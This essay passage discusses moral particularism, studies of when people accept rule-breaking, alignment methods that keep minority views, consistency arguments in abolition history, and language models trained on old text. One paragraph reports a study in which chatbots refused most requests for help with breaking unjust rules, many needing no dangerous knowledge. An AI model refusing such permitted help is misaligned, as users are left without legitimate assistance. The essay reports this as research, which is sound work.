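A compact model can include some exceptions, but the philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that morality has a compact form at all. He defends particularism, the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but taking pleasure in cruelty makes the cruelty worse. On this view, a good judge doesn't need principles, and there may be no finite list of them that matches her verdicts.

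Brad Hooker replied in 2000 that some features always count the same way once we describe them properly. On his view, pleasure may count for an act in one case and against it in another, but pleasure that isn't sadistic always counts in favor. He also argued that people need to rely on each other, and that a particularist's promise would be hard to trust because she might decide that this time her promise gives her no reason to act. The second argument shows at most that a society needs shared principles, which could be true even if particularism is correct. The first is more relevant to a learner, because it suggests that features only seem to reverse when cases are described too crudely.

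Reversals alone don't make judgments hard to compress. A model that can combine two features can handle the stolen book with a few extra bits, although a model that gives each feature one fixed weight can't. Exceptions that followed no pattern would be much harder to compress. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected to particularism by arguing that, if there were no pattern, people could never have learned from a limited number of examples how to apply moral words to new cases. That seems right, but the pattern could still take far longer to describe than any rule people can state.

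### When people accept breaking a rule

People make exceptions even to a rule as simple as waiting in line. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected verdicts from 301 people on 25 reasons for skipping a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. At the deli, for example, someone might have dropped his spoon or want to buy another soda. The share of people who accepted skipping varied gradually across the reasons. Neither "never skip" nor "skip only if you don't want the main service" fitted the results.

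Participants also estimated the effects on everyone involved. The estimate most strongly related to their verdicts was how people would fare if everyone in the same situation skipped the queue. That question compresses many exceptions into one test, though answering it requires knowing a lot about queues.

Awad, Levine and their colleagues see the graded results as a hint that people aren't following a simple rule, but the averages alone don't show this. If 60% of people follow one simple rule and 40% follow another, acceptance will be 60% wherever only the first rule allows skipping. A model of the pooled answers could therefore look subtle even if each person followed a simple rule.

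Jin and colleagues used verdicts like these to test language models of the time on 148 cases about queues, property and the camp's pool. Only 5% of people would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip the queue, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar do so. Answering "no" every time matched the majority in 61% of the cases. Delphi did no better, and in 98% of its errors it stuck to the rule when most people would break it.

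Jin and colleagues then had another model, InstructGPT, consider the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before it answered. This raised its accuracy from 64% to 66%, but its probabilities still differed from the share of people who said yes by an average of 38 percentage points. GPT-3 matched fewer majority verdicts, but its probabilities were off by only 27 points. A model can therefore predict the majority verdict more often than another model and still be worse at predicting how many people disagree with that verdict.

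Newer models respond to context, but not always as people do. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details to dilemmas in which someone might break a moral rule. Some details stressed the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, some described suffering vividly, and some turned a stranger into a relative. Across 22 models, most of these changes made the model 5–15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. Most models responded most strongly to the prevented harm. In a smaller survey, 132 people responded most to the relative (12 points) and least to the prevented harm (8 points).

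A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict whether the same details would sway it. Sensitivity to context can also be a weakness. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding unpleasant but irrelevant text generally made models more likely to break moral rules in clear-cut cases.

Even when a model recognises an exception, it may not act on it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, gave models requests for help with breaking rules that were unjust, illegitimate, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. The 18 set-ups included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. They refused 75% of the requests, and 60% even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. More than half of the refusals discussed the reason why the rule might not deserve obedience. (That figure may be too high, because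 human reviewers found that the model scoring the replies gave credit for such discussion too readily.)

Grok 4 helped most often, with 58% of these requests, but it also helped with 34% of requests to evade fair rules. A refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model judged the rule to be just, since a company may have other reasons to keep its chatbot out of such disputes, but a user who needs the exception still doesn't get it.

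### What each remedy keeps

One remedy is to give each person a separate model, which keeps a record of who holds which view. Keswani and colleagues recommend individual models for kidney decisions because the people they interviewed disagreed about which features of a patient matter at all. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a similar argument about chatbots, citing evidence that models predict minority annotators' labels badly even when they predict the majority's well.

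An individual model has fewer answers to learn from, so it is worse at separating a person's views from her slips. It can also preserve a view she has abandoned. In the kidney interviews, 4 of the 20 people changed their opinions while they talked. When individual models disagree, there still has to be a way to decide who gets the kidney.

Grouping similar people gives each model more data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tests a method that keeps groups' preferences separate during reward learning. The test used 60 simulated raters in three predefined groups, one preferring short replies, one detailed replies and one technical replies. Groups of real people who share moral views are probably harder to identify.

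Another approach is to predict the whole range of verdicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced each reply's single score with a distribution, which is wider when the reply is contested. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. The replies explained only 53% of the variation in the scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the model trained on each kind of rating alone. The method had detected that the raters were using different standards. However, careless mistakes also widen the distribution, so its width doesn't show whether raters actually disagree.

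The lotteries that can represent a circle of judgments don't help a minority much. If one reply beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it, so the reply our 25% prefer is again never chosen. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size, which would restore the minority's 25% share. But users who ask the same moral question may then get different answers by chance.

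Pluralist systems keep the considerations behind the verdicts. The best known is *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen et al., 2024), which lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation and estimates whether each one supports or opposes the act. For a white lie, it might list honesty against the lie and kindness for it. A minority's reason can then appear on the list even if the minority would be outvoted. But the list doesn't show how to weigh the reasons, and the system learned them from text GPT-4 generated, so reasons that GPT-4 tended to leave out are likely to be missing.

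*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should look for agreements that the people affected would accept. It treats a rule as a stored agreement that takes little computation to apply. When a case fits the rule badly and enough is at stake, the model should simulate a negotiation instead. One way to score the possible outcomes is to multiply each person's gains. If one plan gives four people gains of 3, 3, 3 and 0, its score is 0. A plan that gives them 2, 2, 2 and 1 scores 8, so it ranks higher even though its total gain is 7 rather than 9.

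This protects the fourth person's interests even if the other three would outvote her. But it depends on the model estimating her gains correctly, which may be difficult if it has learned mostly from people like the other three.

### Which dissenters are right?

A model that keeps every dissenting judgment can't correct anyone. A developer has to overrule some verdicts, and the percentages alone don't show which. If 75% of judges pass over patients with foreign surnames, the minority is right, but a learner can't distinguish this from the case where 25% do and the majority is right, because the split is 75–25 in both.

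Asking each person more than once would help. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split into opposing camps, but two comparisons can, under fairly mild conditions. The same idea applies to our 25%. If everyone calls the lie wrong at random a quarter of the time, only about 6% will do so twice in a row, compared with about 25% if a quarter of people firmly believe it is wrong. A model can then drop the random dissent without overruling anyone's considered view.

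Firm dissent needs a different test, because prejudices can be firm too. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) builds on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. An objection counts only if anyone in the same position could make it, so personal dislikes don't qualify. A patient denied a kidney because of her surname has such an objection, but a judge who dislikes foreigners doesn't. The judge might instead claim that such patients neglect their treatment, but we can check that against medical records.

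The dissenters' knowledge also matters. The poorer students who wanted to read about the grant understood its value better than the majority did. If the data had included family income, a model could have learned that the students who needed the grant wanted to hear about it, and mentioned it to them without bothering the rest.

Most training sets contain only labels, but to apply any of these tests, developers would also have to collect repeated answers, reasons and some facts about the people giving them. Even with that data, the tests would still give some wrong results, because a prejudice can come with a respectable argument that nobody has yet refuted, and a person can be right that something is wrong long before she can explain why.

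## What do consistency arguments in past moral reforms show?

Many dissenters who now seem to have been right accused the majority of inconsistency. In 1688 four German Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against fellow Quakers who held slaves. According to the National Park Service, it was the first of its kind in Britain's North American colonies. The writers began by asking whether any reader would want to be sold as a slave for life.

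In *Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, they wrote that people at sea fear a strange ship because it might be Turkish and its crew might sell them as slaves. The Friends argued that Christians who keep slaves are worse than Turks, because they call themselves Christians.

They then appealed to a principle their readers already accepted, the golden rule that people should treat others as they want to be treated. TriCollege Libraries' *Protest, 1688* quotes their explanation of the rule: "macking no difference of what generation, descent or Colour they are".

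The protesters also argued that because Quakers agreed that stealing is wrong, and many of the Africans on sale had been stolen, Quakers shouldn't buy them. This argument depends on a factual claim as well as a moral principle. Defenders of the trade often claimed that the people on sale were prisoners from lawful wars, and someone who believed that could condemn theft and still buy slaves. Colour was the other possible justification, and the protesters thought it gave nobody a right to enslave.

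Their opponents didn't have to refute these arguments. The Quakers' Yearly Meeting voted to take no position. Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* attributes this to commercial and personal ties with slaveholders. Philadelphia's Quakers didn't forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

### Arguing about the difference

Later reformers spent more effort rebutting the differences their opponents cited to justify unequal treatment. Mary Wollstonecraft dedicated *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) to Talleyrand, a French politician whose plan for public education prepared girls mainly for domestic life. The French revolutionaries had declared natural rights for all men but left women out of politics. She told them to prove that women lack reason, "to ward off the charge of injustice and inconsistency". She argued that women seemed less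 rational because their upbringing taught them to please men. John Stuart Mill made the same point in 1869, when he called the supposed nature of women "an eminently artificial thing". If they were right, the unequal treatment of women had produced the evidence that seemed to justify it, and a model trained on the record of 1792 would have had strong evidence for the supposed difference.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a speech about the Fourth of July in Rochester, New York, in 1852. His listeners accepted the Declaration of Independence, with its claim that all men are created equal, yet their country held more than three million slaves. Defenders of slavery justified the exception by claiming that slaves were less than men. Douglass replied that slaveholders' own laws already treated slaves as men. By his count, Virginia could put a black man to death for 72 crimes,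 but a white man for only two of them. Slaveholders also had laws against teaching slaves to read, and nobody makes laws like these for animals.

Abraham Lincoln tried a more general method in a private note, tentatively dated to July 1854 in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Notes Regarding Slavery*. He turns each difference a slaveholder might cite into a rule. If lighter people may enslave darker ones, the slaveholder must serve the first man he meets "with a fairer skin". If cleverer people may enslave duller ones, he must serve the first man cleverer than himself. If self-interest gives a right to enslave, anyone who would profit from enslaving him has that right too.

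Each of these rules could also permit someone to enslave the slaveholder, because it depends on a matter of degree. He could avoid this with a rule that doesn't depend on degree, such as "any white person may enslave any black person". But he would then have to give a reason for drawing the line there, and the obvious candidates, such as intelligence, are also matters of degree. So Lincoln's argument defeats anyone who tries to justify the line by those differences, but not someone who insists on it without giving a reason.

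In *Fragment of Notes on Pro-slavery Theology*, written between 1857 and 1858, Lincoln supposes, for the sake of argument, that black people had received less from nature. He writes that this would be a reason to give to them, not to take away the little they had. This reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on settling who is cleverer.

Lincoln didn't apply his own principle fully. In *Fragment of Abraham Lincoln to James N. Brown* (1858), he insists that the Declaration's "men" include black people and that slavery violates it, but disclaims any intention to bring about social and political equality. A later reader could use the same kind of consistency argument against that disclaimer.

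### Consistency in the other direction

All these arguments have the same form. People accept a principle and a practice but cannot point to a relevant difference that reconciles them. As with the kidney volunteer's three conflicting beliefs, they can restore consistency by giving up the practice, finding a difference after all, or giving up the principle.

In 1792 the philosopher Thomas Taylor anonymously published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, in which he pretended to complete the work of Mary Wollstonecraft and Thomas Paine by proving that animals are the equals of humans. He expected readers to find this absurd and conclude that the reasoning about women was flawed. Wollstonecraft could have distinguished women from animals, since she based rights on reason. But Peter Singer, who recounts the parody at the start of *Animal Liberation* (1975), accepts a good part of its conclusion.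 He argues that a pig has no use for a vote but can suffer, so its suffering should count equally with similar human suffering. Singer agrees with Taylor that the reasoning extends to animals, but doesn't think this discredits it.

George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, resolved the conflict between slavery and equality by rejecting equality. In *Sociology for the South* (1854), he denied that people are born with equal rights and said it would be nearer the truth that "some were born with saddles on their backs". Jefferson had used the same image in 1826 to say the opposite. Fitzhugh thought it was a mistake to defend only the enslavement of black people, and argued that slavery was right in general. He was a real counterpart to the coherent villain. His view was worse than those of most slaveholders, but it was more coherent because it had no arbitrary clause about race for Lincoln to attack.

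Lincoln saw that defenders of slavery could make their views consistent by rejecting the principle of equality. In *Fragment of a Speech on Slavery* (1858), he accuses pro-slavery newspapers and senators of trying to replace the standard that all men are created equal with a right of one class to enslave another. Both sides were moving towards consistency, so we need some reason to trust the principle more than the practice before we can say which side was correcting a mistake.

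Lincoln and Douglass both made consistency arguments against slavery. Douglass told his audience that no man on earth "does not know that slavery is wrong for him". In *Fragment on Slavery II*, Lincoln writes that even the least educated slave constantly knows he is wronged, although people had filled volumes with proofs that slavery is good. He adds that slavery's defenders never volunteer to be slaves. Their judgments about enslaving others conflict with their judgments about being enslaved themselves, and they profit from the first. This was Hanson's second warning sign of a mistaken intuition.

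### What changed people's minds?

In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give arguments like these a central role. In what they call moral consistency reasoning, one person shows another that she is treating two cases differently although they are alike by her own standards. Noticing this is uncomfortable, and it can change her feelings about a case as well as her stated opinion. They draw on ordinary disputes and on psychological research into how emotion and reasoning affect each other. The order effects in the trolley studies fit their account, since people who have just condemned pushing someone in front of the trolley judge turning it more harshly. But people in those studies adjusted one verdict to match another without any sign that the result was better.

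Kumar also stresses personal contact. He and two psychologists argued that prejudice against gay people fell unusually fast in the United States partly because gay people belong to families of every class and region. When gay people came out, many others discovered that they were already close to someone in the group they had condemned. A consistency argument has more force for someone who can no longer believe in the supposed difference between gay people and everyone else.

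Singer's explanation, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), gives reason a larger role. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to each other in terms that others can accept. Once they have learned to set aside their own interests in favour of the group's, they can ask why the group's interests should count for more than those of outsiders. Concern then spreads from family to tribe, nation, humanity and animals. Singer illustrates the narrower concern that later moralists rejected with an ancient Greek epitaph, which describes a man who had killed seven enemies in battle as having brought sorrow to nobody on earth.

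More recent evidence also indicates that the moral circle has grown, at least in print. In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern*, Leach and colleagues (2023) measured which words appear in similar contexts in nineteenth- and twentieth-century writing, and found that words for moral concern became more closely associated with words for people, animals and the environment. Singer's escalator of reason is only one possible cause of this change.

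Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that the direction of moral change supports moral realism. Over a few centuries, societies with different religions and traditions have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the legal subordination of women. He thinks the best explanation is that people gradually overcame their biases and came closer to moral facts that already existed. Cultural drift should have moved societies in different directions.

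This is Lewis's argument about witnesses applied to nations, and it has the same weakness, because the nations were in contact with one another. Britain used treaties and its navy to press other countries to stop trading in slaves, and later reformers in different countries read the same declarations of rights. Some countries may also have changed because they became richer or more dependent on educated workers. Huemer can reply that the economic explanation doesn't fit the most famous case well, since the historian Seymour Drescher has argued that Britain's slave trade was still profitable when Parliament abolished it in 1807. But other causes remain possible, and even a real convergence shows only that something moved societies in the same direction.

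Elizabeth Anderson argued in a 2014 lecture on British abolition that moral argument alone rarely moved slaveholders. The golden rule had been familiar for centuries while slavery flourished, and people with power over others are good at finding reasons to keep it. In her account, change came from what she calls contention, which included petitions, boycotts and resistance by enslaved people. Emancipation then tested the planters' predictions of idleness and chaos, and the conduct of freed people gave others a chance to see that those predictions were wrong.

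Other facts about Britain support her view. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, soon after a large revolt in Jamaica, and paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation. It would hardly have needed to outvote and compensate them if they had been convinced that slavery was wrong.

Still, in 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, mostly from people who had never owned a slave. Consistency arguments may persuade bystanders far more easily than people who profit from a practice, and the bystanders then press for reform. Douglass seems to have thought something similar about his own audience. He told them that the country did not lack arguments, and that "it is not light that is needed, but fire".

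All four accounts rely on the same few famous cases, which raises a problem of selection. We remember the Germantown protest because we accept its conclusion. Few histories of moral progress include the consistency argument eugenicists made early in the twentieth century, that people who breed cattle and dogs with care shouldn't leave human breeding to chance. That argument helped win support for laws under which American states sterilised some 60,000 people.

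Suppose that later generations accept the conclusions of 30 out of 100 consistency arguments, and that historians remember all 30 of those but only 7 of the other 70. They will know of 37 arguments, 30 of which succeeded, so the method will seem to work 81% of the time when its real rate is 30%. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to collect every charge of inconsistency made in, say, the pamphlets of a given decade, regardless of how each dispute ended. Even then, acceptance by later generations would be a doubtful measure of success, because some of the arguments helped form the standards that those generations use.

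### A learner trained on the verdicts of 1780

Imagine a learner that receives verdicts from 1780 on seizing people and selling them. Half the cases concern Europeans, and 95% of the judges condemn the act. The other half concern Africans, and 20% condemn it. (These percentages are invented, but the gap was surely large.) Using the same calculation as for the trolley and footbridge cases:

One rate: H(0.575) = 0.984 bits per verdict

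Two rates: ½·H(0.95) + ½·H(0.20) = 0.504 bits per verdict

Separating the victims by race saves 0.48 bits per verdict. If the clause takes 10 bits to encode and the second rate takes ½·log₂ N, the learner should adopt the clause after about 26 verdicts. The trolley distinction needed 190. Even if each bit of the model counted ten times as much, the learner would adopt the clause after about 300 verdicts. A stronger preference for simple rules is therefore a poor way to derive abolition from these data. With 1,000 verdicts, the learner would drop the clause only if it were assigned a length of about 475 bits or more, and a developer who set the length that high would in effect have decided the question in advance.

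Changing whose verdicts the learner sees has a much larger effect. In the first American census, in 1790, about 18% of the population was enslaved. If all of them and 20% of everyone else condemned the sale of Africans, 34% of the population would condemn it, and the learner's top answer would still permit it. In Jamaica, about nine people in ten were enslaved. On the same assumptions, a sample of the whole island would condemn the sale 92% of the time. A race clause would be worth adding only after several thousand verdicts, and even then it wouldn't change the top answer. The makeup of the sample, rather than coherence, would lead the learner to oppose slavery there.

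Coherence could do more if the data also included general principles. Suppose someone in 1780 professes that all people have equal rights and also holds six verdicts:

- Parliament may not tax colonists without their consent.
- A king may not jail a subject without trial.
- Africans may be held as slaves.
- A wife must obey her husband.
- Men without property may not vote.
- A master may whip his servant.

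Equal rights fit the first two verdicts and conflict with the other four. Fitzhugh's principle, that some people are born to rule and others to obey, fits the last four and conflicts with the first two. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, a person who adopts either principle and revises everything to match it gets the maximum score for account and systematicity, so the two outlooks differ only in faithfulness. With eight sentences in all, adopting equality means reversing four starting commitments, which gives a faithfulness score of 1 − (4/8)² = .75. Adopting the principle of rank means reversing three, including the belief in equality, which gives 1 − (3/8)² = .86, so rank scores higher overall whatever the weights.

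Suppose people have already changed their minds about servants and voting. Equality then reverses only two commitments and scores .94, while rank reverses five and scores .61. The same method now also favours freeing the slaves and the wives. So coherence can extend a reform that has already begun, but in this example something else has to start it. Protest and experience, which Anderson emphasises, could start it by changing particular verdicts. The result also depends on which verdicts are on the list. If people had held ten verdicts about subordination and one about liberty, two early reforms would not have been enough.

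Some of the necessary material existed by 1780. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law that year, and its preamble gives gratitude for independence as a reason to "extend a portion of that freedom to others". Enslaved men had petitioned the Massachusetts legislature in 1777, arguing that every principle behind America's break with Britain supported their freedom. Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved in Boston, had published a book of poems in 1773, which was evidence against the claim that Africans lacked the intellect for freedom. But Thomas Jefferson dismissed her poems as beneath criticism, and if a learner's training data came from what educated white men wrote, it would have contained many such dismissals for every book like hers.

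Coherence would favour abolition only if the data included a strong commitment to equality, enough verdicts that already followed from it, and reliable evidence against the supposed differences. Testimony from enslaved people would help with all three. The learner would also need a reason not to treat race itself as a morally relevant difference. Ordinary training on verdicts doesn't provide one, but wide reflective equilibrium does, because it requires background theories to explain why a distinction matters.

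### Models that have read only old text

We cannot test any of this with a modern language model, because its training data includes the outcome of the dispute. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposes training models only on text from before a given date and checking whether they can arrive at later ideas. His examples are mostly scientific, such as whether a model trained on text up to 1600 could discover Newton's laws. Abolition would be a natural moral example.

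One of the largest such models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text up to 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences about twelve contested practices with a judgment and a reason. The practices included married women taking paid jobs, women holding high office, contraception and interracial marriage, but not slavery. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of the twelve, but that total doesn't show how Talkie answered the questions about women. Its answer on interracial marriage was that such marriages are unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony".

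Yakura and colleagues chose the questions because they were contested, so ten out of twelve is weak evidence of how often the models would disagree in general. They also compared Talkie's answers with the oldest available opinion polls, from 1936 onwards, and the answers matched the majority's on five of eight questions.

In an experiment with 240 people, about half talked to Talkie, and some of them pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by other standards. The Germantown protesters had made the same argument. Training on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) had not made Talkie's principle and its verdicts agree. However, Yakura and colleagues grouped these conversations informally and didn't measure how often the conflict arose. Some of Talkie's talk of equality may also be modern, because the developers' page, *talkie 13b*, says they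 trained the chat version partly on the preferences of another language model that acted as a judge.

Other historical models also repeat the prejudices of their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports this for a classical Chinese model's views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), a model of nineteenth-century English places "progress" close to "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while a modern model places it close to "improvement" and "invention". *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two Polish models trained on text from before 1918. When prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote in the style of a population study and invented contradictory numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 Jews in the whole province a few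 lines later. This is anecdotal, with only one sample from each model, but the larger model's output expressed the hostility in a more respectable form and was no more consistent.

These results don't show what people in the past believed. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* notes that the characters Talkie generates tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen, the sort of people who got into print. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, warn that compressing documents into a model may also reduce the differences between them, which for moral questions could mean losing dissenting views. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, report that models trained this way reproduce a period's normative judgments more reliably than modern models prompted to role-play. That makes them useful to historians, but it isn't evidence that they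 improve on those judgments.

Slavery is harder to test than women's rights, because a model with a cutoff of 1913 or 1930 was trained on text about abolition. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, but most date from after 1800, which leaves little text to train a model with a cutoff of 1780. Their filters also let through some text from after 1913. Their model had learned of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because a library had catalogued a long-running series under the year it began. They add that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked events.

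Another approach is to train a modern model further on old text, but the model's original training data already includes the outcome of past reforms. *ProgressGym* (2024) provides 18 historical models covering nine centuries, along with benchmarks for following and predicting changes in values. A model that predicts the next change well may have learned which way opinion tends to move, rather than how to find and resolve a conflict in the opinions of its own time.

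A direct test would train two models on the same text from before 1780 and reward one for making its principles and verdicts agree. The researchers would then compare the two models' verdicts on slavery, and repeat the experiment without the writings of Quakers and enslaved people in the training text. They should also record whether the rewarded model ever reaches consistency by giving up the principle of equality, as Fitzhugh did.
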